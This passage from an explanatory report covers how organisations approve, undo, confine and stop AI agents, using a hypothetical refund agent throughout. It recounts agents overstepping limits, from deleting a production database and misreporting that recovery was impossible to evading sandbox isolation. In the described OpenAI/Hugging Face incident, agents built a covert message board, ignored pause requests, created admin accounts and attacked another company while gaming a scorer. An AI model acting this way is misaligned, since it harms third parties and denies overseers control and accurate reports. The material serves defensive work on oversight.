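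The information shown to the reviewer probably matters more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the raw command, which technical users may be able to judge but other people usually can't. Jarmak says a reviewer should see the action, its target and details, the evidence behind it and the expected side effects. For the refund agent, a useful request might read: "Refund $340 to the card used for order 4417. The warehouse scanned the return on 12 May. No earlier refund has been made. The shop cannot recall this payment."

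People may also judge whole plans better than they judge single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste, but they show that users consider the plans. Jarmak suggests that one approval can cover a fixed series of steps on one service, as long as deletions and changes to credentials or access rules still need separate approval.

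An agent must not be able to get around a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to reach the goal after a user denies a request, and one practitioner couldn't tell whether an agent that did so was still respecting the limit. If the supervisor refuses a $340 refund, the agent could try two payments of $170, so the amount limit counts all refunds for an order together. The supervisor's approval should also cover only one order and one amount, and the refund service should block the payment without it rather than just record the refusal.

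An automated check can make some of the routine decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway it towards approval. It is designed to block actions such as searching files for other credentials after a login error, which the PocketOS agent did. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

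The check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic says that the check shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes. Such a check is better than a tired reviewer, but it still relies on a model's judgement, so it can fail where a fixed $200 limit would not.

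### Do narrow permissions get in the way?

Restricting an agent can make its work worse. Jarmak cites a practitioner's account of a year of agent deployments inside one organisation. According to the practitioner, agents with overly narrow permissions made decisions without seeing the whole situation, while small mistakes by agents with broad permissions had large consequences. One person's account can't show how common either problem is, but both are plausible. If the refund agent can't read the courier's delivery records, it can't tell a late parcel from one that the customer never sent, so it will either guess or send every unclear case to the supervisor.

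Jarmak proposes setting read and write access separately. The practitioner's account is a reason to give agents broader read access, but not broader write access. The refund agent can read the order, the warehouse scan, the courier's record and the customer's earlier refunds, but it can refund only one order, up to $200, to the original card.

Read access is also risky, because an agent can disclose anything it can read. The shop can withhold information the agent doesn't need for refunds, such as customers' dates of birth, and restrict where the agent sends the rest. An agent that can read a customer's full order history but can message only that customer can't send the history to a stranger, though it could still tell the customer something meant only for staff.

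Some useful actions will still fail, and the shop can find them by recording why the system refused each request. If the refund service turns down 40 valid requests a week because customers' original cards have expired, the manager can add store credit as a permitted destination without giving the agent a key that can pay any card.

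## Which actions can be undone?

Permissions wide enough for an agent to do its job also let it make some mistakes, and the harm then depends partly on whether anyone can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. The refund agent can take actions of every class:

- No change: it looks up order 4417, which leaves nothing to undo.
- Reversible: it marks the order "refund pending". Setting the old status again restores the order exactly.
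- Compensable: it books a courier to collect a parcel. The shop can cancel, but the courier keeps a $5 fee. A second action offsets the first without fully reversing it.
- Irreversible: it emails a customer's address to a stranger, and no later message can make the stranger forget it.

Zhai and colleagues confusingly call the first class "idempotent". The word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether done once or twice. Marking an order "refund pending" fits that description but still changes the order.

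They also show that an action's class sets a minimum cost for correcting a mistake. It follows from the definitions that correcting a compensable action always costs something and that an irreversible one can't be corrected. Neither a better model nor better planning can lower this minimum, so an organisation that wants to reduce it has to change the tools or the order of the steps before the agent acts.

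### Who can restore it, at what cost and by when

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes and says more about who does the restoring. It counts an action as restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, whoever took the action already has permission to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. If the customer has already seen "refund pending" in her account, the status change fails the third condition, even if it is reversed.

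| | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | No change, reversible, compensable, irreversible | No effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, irreversible |
| Who may restore the state | Not specified | Whoever took the action; if recovery needs another person, the action is hard to recover |
| Cost | Usually small for reversible actions, always above zero for compensable ones | Limited and knowable in advance for compensable actions; otherwise the action is hard to recover |
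| Time | Not specified | An optional entry for how long undo remains possible |

The two schemes classify a mistaken $60 refund differently. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, although the customer could offset the mistake by repaying the money. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the refund is hard to recover because the shop needs the customer's cooperation. Their classification is more useful to the shop because the manager can tell from it whom to contact.

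Both schemes understate how much reversibility depends on time. A hotel booking with free cancellation until 6 pm is compensable at 5:59 and may be irreversible two minutes later. An organisation should therefore record a deadline for every action it counts as reversible or compensable.

An action's class can also be hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, putting 333 in the no-effect class and 115 in the irreversible class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. He mostly approved the model's suggestions in batches, so his review isn't an independent check, but it shows how much the ratings depend on assumptions about who sees a change and who can repair it.

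Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on the software. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The shop should try each undo in a test environment before relying on it.

### Undoing a task with several steps

A task with several steps may need several compensations. Database researchers developed the saga pattern for this problem, and Zhai and colleagues credit it to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. It works as follows:

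1. The designer divides the task into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action.
2. The program carries out the first step and records that it succeeded.
3. It continues through the remaining steps in the same way.
4. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps may rely on earlier ones. A program that cancelled a flight first might lose the booking number it needs to cancel the airport transfer.

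Suppose an agent arranges a trip to a trade fair, with these invented prices:

| Step | Price | Compensating action | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | $400 | Cancel the flight | $50 |
| Book a hotel | $300 | Cancel the room | Free until 6 pm, then impossible |
| Buy a ticket to the fair | $150 | Return the ticket | $20 |

The agent books the flight and hotel at 5:50 pm, then finds that the fair has sold out. If it cancels both immediately, the trip costs $50. But if the ticket site doesn't report the failed purchase until 6:10, the hotel refuses to cancel, and the agent can't undo that booking.

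If the program stops there, the shop has paid $700 for a trip that nobody will take. Cancelling the flight doesn't depend on the hotel, so the program should still cancel it, which reduces the loss to $350. It should then pass the hotel booking to a person, who might persuade the hotel to move the date. Retrying the hotel cancellation makes sense if the hotel's system was only busy and a second request does no harm, but it is pointless after the deadline.

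The agent would have avoided the loss by trying to buy the ticket first, because it would have had nothing to cancel. In general, steps that often fail should come before steps that are hard to undo. Zhai and colleagues similarly suggest postponing irreversible steps.

They also propose a rule for how far back to go when a user changes the request partway through. Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, and goes back to just before it. In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the algorithm undoes everything after that point. If the user wanted a different hotel, it would also cancel a ticket the agent had bought after booking the first hotel, even though the user still wanted the ticket.

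### Restoring the agent's memory is not enough

When the refund agent misreads a warehouse code and refunds a customer for a kettle the customer still has, the shop has three repairs to make. It has to correct the agent's memory, which contains the false note "goods received"; repair the workflow, in which the stock agent has put the kettle on sale; and reverse the effect in the world by getting the $60 back. Only the first repair is always possible, because the harness can delete text from the model's prompt.

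*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's memory together with the files it was working on. Before the model chooses each action, the system saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace. If the agent gets stuck, it can pick an earlier checkpoint. The system then restores both and adds a note from the agent about what went wrong. The system can't undo network requests or anything the agent did through an outside service.

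Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in order. After each failed submission, the agent learned only the first unmet requirement. A run failed if this was the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it simply carried on after each failure and 87.8% with AgentRewind. On a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

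In another test, agents continued each of 50 failed runs from the same point, both with and without AgentRewind. They recovered in 30% of the runs with it and in 8% without it.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue image files without changing six that had been deliberately damaged. When run with a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the damaged files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs to the library each time, and none of its 26 restarts succeeded. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and finished the task.

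Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Conversation and files, with a note about the failure | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Nothing; the agent carries on | 62.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files gave worse results than restoring nothing, probably because the agent had lost its detailed record of changes that were still in place. This suggests that the shop shouldn't reset a confused refund agent without also checking what it has already paid.

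The tests measured completed tasks, not harm prevented. They also used a checking program that alerted the agent whenever its work was wrong, whereas the refund agent has no similar way to learn that a kettle never arrived.

There is still little research on recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 27 (6%) offered any rollback mechanism, meaning a way to reverse the decisions and side effects that a bad stored record caused. That count combines all three kinds of repair, and they believe that mechanisms for reversing outside effects are rarer than the total suggests. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

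The figure of 27 is approximate. A second person classified a sample, and of the 19 works that at least one of the two labelled as covering rollback, they agreed on only 11. The figure also counts research papers, so it doesn't measure the share of products with an undo function. But 269 of the works dealt with retrieving stored information, and labelling errors can't explain a difference that large.

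### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

An organisation can also check for a way back before it lets an agent act. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a sequence of undo steps each time an agent proposes a change. People write the list of possible undo steps in advance and give each one a weight w, up to 1, for how confident they are in it. The gate then scores each step:

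- An exact inverse scores w.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 that the same people choose.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an outside effect nobody can reverse, scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose the agent proposes the flight and hotel together at 5:50 pm. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, cancelling the flight scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Cancelling the hotel scores 0.99 because it is before 6 pm. The sequence therefore scores 0.855, and the gate allows both bookings. At 6:10 pm, the agent can no longer cancel the hotel. The score applies only at the time of the check, so it doesn't guarantee that the undo will work later.

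Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Airline scores rose for four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shop scores fell for five of the six, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately request and which are the refund agent's whole job.

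The airline results don't show that the search for undo steps caused the gains. In a separate test, a version that could find almost no undo steps, and so blocked nearly every change, gained about as much as the full version (0.087 against 0.080). Task scores also don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

The shop could send low-scoring actions to a supervisor instead of blocking them, but that may not save the supervisor much work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to records of 1,209 runs without an attack and found that an agent would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have required 1,895 requests. The shop would gain more from making its common risky action, the refund, easier to undo.

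### Giving people time to undo

Railway delays permanent deletion. Abdelwahab explains that its dashboard already kept deleted storage volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the direct route the PocketOS agent used had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident. A delay protects data only if it covers every route an agent can use.

Someone also has to notice the deletion within the 48-hour delay. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 pm on Friday and nobody looks until 9 am on Monday, 64 hours have passed. An automatic alert to someone on duty would make the delay much more useful.

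Backups can restore data when people discover a deletion late, but they lack any changes made since the last copy. Restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to a day of bookings, while delaying the deletion keeps everything. An organisation therefore needs both, with the backup kept separate, like the off-site copies that saved PocketOS's data. Railway keeps such off-site copies whether or not a customer sets up backups, and Abdelwahab says Railway now also delays deleting ordinary backups.

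The shop can apply the same idea to money. Suppose its refund service records each refund immediately but waits 48 hours before sending the money. During that time, the shop can cancel a wrong refund without losing any money.

The 48-hour hold on refunds prevents losses only if the shop finds a wrong refund, confirms the mistake and cancels the payment before the hold ends. To find wrong refunds, the shop needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Ordinary software could compare the held refunds with the courier's delivery records every night. This would check each refund within 24 hours, leaving staff at least a day to confirm any mistake and cancel the payment.

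Suppose again that the agent wrongly refunds 20 kettles a day, worth $1,200 in total, and that the comparison catches 80% of these refunds. The shop then loses $240 a day. If the comparison ran only once a week, five of the seven days' refunds would already have gone out by the time it ran. It would catch 80% of the other two days' refunds, or about 23% of the week's total, and the shop would lose about $926 a day.

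If the shop notices a stream of wrong refunds only when its account balance falls, the hold would also delay that warning by two days, when the first payments will already be leaving. The shop should instead base its alarm on the total value of refunds on hold. If the nightly comparison fails to run, the refund service should keep holding the money, because otherwise a software fault would release every unchecked payment.

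The hold makes honest customers wait for their refunds. At 1,000 refunds a day, about 2,000 people would be waiting at any time. The shop can shorten the wait by releasing a refund as soon as the courier's record confirms delivery. The hold doesn't help if the agent has already emailed a customer's address to someone else.

### When recovery does harm

Restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat an action that already took effect. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 14:01, after the agent has checked for earlier refunds. The agent issues a $60 refund at 14:02, and the harness crashes at 14:03. When the harness restores the checkpoint, the agent has no record of the refund and issues it again.

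A payment service can recognise a repeated request if both copies carry the same reference. But Ding and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues showing that an agent restored from a checkpoint may word its request slightly differently, which makes the service treat it as new. Restoring the agent can also make an approval it has already used valid again. The shop's refund service should therefore create the payment reference itself, from the order and the approved refund, and keep used approvals in a record that restoring a checkpoint can't overwrite.

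AgentRewind avoids part of this problem because it doesn't repeat the steps before the chosen checkpoint. But the agent redoes the work after that checkpoint, so a payment made during that work could still happen twice.

Recovery can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit, which erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared the two states would have missed the loss.

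If the shop restored last night's copy of the refund log, it would lose today's genuine entries, and the agent might pay those customers a second time. It is safer to correct the false entries individually, or to restore the copy and then add today's payments from the payment service's records before the agent starts again.

An agent that has just made a mistake may be badly placed to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two cases from 2025. In one, Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and lost a user's files by trying to move them there. When the user asked it to reverse the moves, it searched for the files in the folder that had never been created. In the other, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back.

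Vanlightly argues that recovery may need to run outside the agent, using logs, older versions and read-only backups that the agent can't damage. The agents in both cases were wrong about what had happened or what was still possible, though two cases are too few to tell how often agents fail at repairs. In the shop, someone should first stop the refund agent, then work from the payment service's and courier's records rather than the agent's account of what it did.

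## How can a running agent be confined and stopped?

People have to stop the refund agent before they can repair the damage it has done. Until it stops, the harm depends on containment, the technical measures that limit what an agent can affect when it departs from procedures, whatever it decides. The best-known measure is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted access to files, networks and other systems.

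### What each layer limits

Huang and Zhou recommend nesting several limits, from a sandbox for the agent's process, through file and network restrictions, to limits on request rate and spending. The table adds a time limit and monitoring, and shows what these layers could do in the shop.

| Layer | What it does in the shop | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine, so a bad command can't damage the shop's other software | Wrong refunds through the payment service |
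| File isolation | Shows the agent only the files for the current request | Misuse of what those files contain |
| Network restrictions | Let the agent contact only the refund, order, warehouse and email services | An email to the wrong customer |
| Rate limit | Accepts at most two refunds a minute | A slow series of wrong refunds |
| Time limit | Ends each run after 15 minutes | Harm within those 15 minutes, or in the next run |
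| Monitoring | Raises an alarm about unusual activity | Everything, until someone or something acts on the alarm |

File isolation would probably have kept the PocketOS agent from finding its token, but a time limit would not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

The rate limit reduces the shop's largest possible loss the most. It slows the uncapped agent from 20 refunds a minute to two, so the agent could pay out $300,000 in 30 minutes instead of $3 million. The shop averages 0.7 refunds a minute, so the limit seldom delays refunds on an ordinary day. But if 300 valid requests arrive in one hour, 180 will have to wait.

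Huang and Zhou point out that tighter containment also makes an agent less capable, though they don't measure by how much. They suggest using the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its task. Containment can also let an agent work without asking for approval. Their example is the command-line version of Codex, which can do this because its sandbox limits the damage.

### Layers that fail together

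Like repeated checks on an agent's work, layers protect much less if they share a cause of failure.

The shop's refund service applies the limit on each payment, the rate limit and the daily budget, and it also writes the log that the alarm reads. One software fault could switch off all three limits and leave a log that looks normal. The shop can protect itself by keeping only enough money for a few days' refunds in the payment account, which the payment provider won't let anyone overdraw. It can also base the alarm on the provider's records, and read them with a credential that neither the agent nor the refund service holds.

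### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

At OpenAI, agents used one shared service to get around several layers of isolation. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, a closed-off software environment with no direct access to the internet, and agents in different runs were not supposed to communicate. They could install software only from an internal package service, and many runs used the same credential for it. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block attacks, to measure what the models could do without them.

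The agents came to use the package service as a message board and as their route to the internet. Several warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package service fail.

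OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, but the runs still shared the service. The people leading the response also didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

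Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate because the data left out a small part of the activity and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data.

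Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI says they also gained administrator-level access to a group of servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether they had reached partners' or customers' data.

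The investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face later analyzed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Their account is probably better on this point because Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from their actions. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

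Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and concerned activity on its own systems. OpenAI linked that activity to the intrusion the next day.

The alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, took control of a server and created an administrator account. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family by 23 July, but found another copy running on 29 July.

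### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment and now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding network have separate controls on what those machines can reach, so one failure shouldn't be enough to let code get out.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors of models' written reasoning were not running during these tests. It now requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system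 would catch other kinds of departure.

Changing how models behave also helps. In preliminary tests, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and harness from its products. But if 700 agents would otherwise join an attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves seven, and a single agent started the message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents either as agents become more capable, so an organisation needs both security controls and changes to model behaviour.

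### The order of a stop

The shop should write its stop procedure before it needs one, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Block new actions. The refund service refuses every payment the agent requests. This takes seconds, and nobody needs to know the cause yet.
2. Revoke credentials. The shop disables the agent's identity and any credentials that the agent created or could have copied.
3. Halt queued and delegated work. The shop freezes refunds that are waiting for payment, cancels the email helper's task and suspends the stock agent's nightly run.
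4. Preserve records. Someone copies the prompts, tool calls and payment records before anyone restarts or cleans a system.
5. Assess. Staff find out what the agent did, which records it affected and why it happened.
6. Recover. They repair the damage and restart the agent with limited access, once they have fixed the cause.

Revoking the agent's original credential may not be enough to cut off its access. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The day before, agents running another internal model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

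Restarting too early can undo the steps taken to contain an agent. On 5 July, OpenAI sensibly took the package service offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials. But it resumed testing two days later without understanding what the agents were doing.

### Why asking the model to stop is not enough

A message asking an agent to stop only adds text to the model's prompt. The harness may not deliver it until the current call ends, and the model may continue after the message arrives. Helpers and other runs may never receive it. Summer Yue sent three such messages and still had to run to her computer to stop the agent.

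Other text that an agent reads can also outweigh the request. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. In another message, an agent complained that others had ignored requests to pause.

A stop enforced by the refund service works regardless of what the model reads or decides. It can still miss a payment that is already on its way, so the service should check for a stop immediately before sending each payment. The shop should block the agent's payments first. It can then also ask the agent to stop, since a cooperative agent may report what it was doing.

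Stopping the uncapped refund agent after three minutes instead of 30 cuts the possible loss from $3 million to $300,000, but the shop can only stop it that quickly with software. If an alarm goes off after 40 refunds in two minutes and the refund service blocks the agent within another minute, the agent runs for no more than three minutes. If the shop has to find someone to disable the key after the alarm, that takes ten minutes, so the agent runs for 12 minutes and can lose $1.2 million.

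### False alarms and step limits

Automatic stops also interrupt agents that are working properly. Suppose a monitor reads all 1,000 of the shop's daily runs, catches 80% of harmful departures and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. If one run in 10,000 contains a harmful departure, the shop gets ten false alarms a day and a real one about every 12 days, or about 125 false alarms for each real one.

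If every alarm stopped all refunds for half an hour, the shop could go without refunds for five hours a day. If an alarm held only the flagged refund, ten customers a day would wait half an hour. It makes sense to hold single refunds on weak evidence and stop the whole agent only on strong evidence, such as 40 refunds in two minutes when one or two are normal. Even that alarm can be false, for example when the warehouse system comes back after an outage and many valid refunds become due together.

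Staff need a rule for what to do while they can't tell whether an alarm is genuine. OpenAI's responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. In June the default was to let the activity continue, and the run continued.

OpenAI's rule suits cases where waiting could do much more harm than pausing. For the shop, a half-hour pause delays about 21 refunds, while half an hour of uncapped wrong refunds could cost $3 million. With a $10,000 budget, the shop could reasonably let the agent continue while someone checks. The rule is slow for an agent that can do damage quickly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. The uncapped refund agent could lose $6 million in that time. OpenAI is working on tools that stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

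An organisation can also limit how many steps an agent may take, or how long it may work, before it has to stop. OpenAI's findings give some support for such limits, because its agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A limit would have ended some attempts at these tasks earlier, but it would also have made the test less useful, because OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do with a great deal of effort.

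Suppose 95% of the shop's refunds need at most ten tool calls, another 4% need 11 to 20, and 1% need more. If the supervisor takes three minutes to finish each interrupted case, the limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Cases passed to the supervisor each day | Supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 50 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 20 calls | 10 | 30 minutes |

The interrupted cases will probably be the unusual ones that the shop wanted an agent for. If the agent knows about the limit, it may also skip the warehouse check to finish in time. A limit can end a run after the payment but before the log entry, which is another reason for the refund service to write the entry itself.

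### Airlock: stopping only the affected work

When several agents share information, stopping one may do too little and stopping all of them may do too much. If the refund agent writes a false "goods received" in the log, the stock agent and the purchasing agent can act on it after the refund agent has stopped. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, describe a system that stops only the work that used the faulty information. It works as follows:

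1. A trusted program on each computer handles all messages between agents and all their actions on outside systems. It records which task read which information. The agents don't hold the outside systems' credentials.
2. When someone or something raises an alarm about an output, a central controller marks that output as tainted. It then marks every task that used the output, every task that used those tasks' results, and so on.
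3. In the default mode, full quarantine, the controller pauses every tainted task and blocks its outputs.
4. In the selective mode, the controller looks for the set of blocks that keeps tainted work away from protected actions and interrupts the least healthy work. It can leave a tainted task running if the task can't reach a protected action.

In the shop, the selective mode might take away the stock agent's permission to put goods on sale but let it keep answering staff questions.

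A block helps only if it arrives in time, so the selective mode counts one only when:

time now + planning allowance + delay in reaching the computer < earliest time of the harmful action

By default, the allowance is 0.05 seconds and the delay is 0.4 seconds. The controller can therefore rely on a block if the stock agent would need two seconds to put the missing kettle on sale, but has to look for one that takes effect sooner if the agent could do it in 0.3 seconds. Because these delays are estimates, the controller can apply wider holds first. It releases them only when the records from each computer show that the narrower blocks are working.

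Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the stop functions in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. They ran scripted workers through the same tasks and inserted a fault in each run. The last column shows the median share of at-risk but unaffected work that was completed without being repeated.

| Method | Runs with no faulty protected action after the alarm | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
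| Cancel the faulty agent's tasks | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective mode | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The difference between Airlock's two modes in these tests could easily be due to chance. It was much clearer when faults spread very fast. In that case, full quarantine kept 54% of healthy work, while the selective mode kept all of it.

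They also ran 161 tests with language models that controlled lamps and posted announcements in a set of meeting rooms. In both modes, no wrong lamp command or announcement went through after the alarm. When the fault began with the main planning agent, an assistant still answered five of six questions correctly in the selective mode but answered none under full quarantine.

The selective mode protects only the actions its users list. In a simpler smart-home test with a late alarm, it stopped every wrong lamp command, but the assistant gave about 33 wrong answers per run because replies weren't protected. To keep its agents from giving customers false information, the shop has to list messages as well as payments.

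### When to stop everything instead

Airlock assumes that every action goes through the trusted programs, that those programs work, that agents don't try to get around them, and that the alarm identifies the right source. In the main comparisons, the researchers supplied a correct alarm. In another test, Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but those faults were agents exceeding their permissions or time limits, and a plausible "goods received" might not trigger the detectors.

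Zhan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of the problem, but Airlock might well have failed there because those agents took control of the infrastructure that was supposed to contain them. There were also far more of them. When the researchers tried 63 agents on 63 simulated sites, the controller's records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the alarm.

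Stopping every agent does not require a record of which agent read what, so it is the better choice when agents may be attacking the controls or nobody knows where the fault began. Airlock suits a small group of agents with an ordinary data error, if someone can identify the faulty entry. The shop's three agents fit that description, but with so few, the shop might stop all three and accept some lost work.

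### What US banks were doing in November 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened control of their own agents after the Hugging Face incident, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They are restricting agents' credentials and access, separating agents from critical systems, and limiting how long each agent runs and how much work it does. They also keep passwords and activity records where agents can't reach them, so an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did.

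The banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it has started. They are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. The account comes from unnamed sources, and some details come from only one of them, so it doesn't show how many banks have each control or how well the controls work. The sources said no bank had suffered a similar incident.

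One source said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, in case they have to shut an agent down. A backup process is easy to overlook, but without one, people hesitate to use a stop that halts the business. If the refund agent is off for a day and a clerk needs three minutes per refund, the 1,000 requests take 50 hours of work. A shop without six or seven spare clerks should decide in advance which refunds can wait.

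### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the proposal, the developer would need evidence of safety before continuing, whereas on 27 June the ExploitGym run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it.

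The shop could make a small safety case for its refund agent. Its main claim might be that the agent can't lose more than $10,000 between reviews. That depends on narrower claims, each of which someone can test:

- Every refund goes through the refund service. The tester tries to pay without it and confirms that the payment provider refuses.
- The service enforces the budget across all runs. The tester requests refunds from ten runs at once.
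- The limit holds if the agent's own machine fails. The tester restarts the machine partway through a run.

A safety case is unreliable if it rests on an assumption that nobody thought to examine. In early May, OpenAI could have argued that its agents had no direct internet access and got their software through a separate service, but that argument would have missed what the agents could do with the service. By the end of May, a team had seen forbidden internet access, which should have been enough to withdraw the case and pause the tests.

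Someone therefore needs the authority to withdraw a safety case when new evidence contradicts it or the system changes. If the shop connects its agent to a second payment provider, the $10,000 claim can't be relied on until someone tests that route too.
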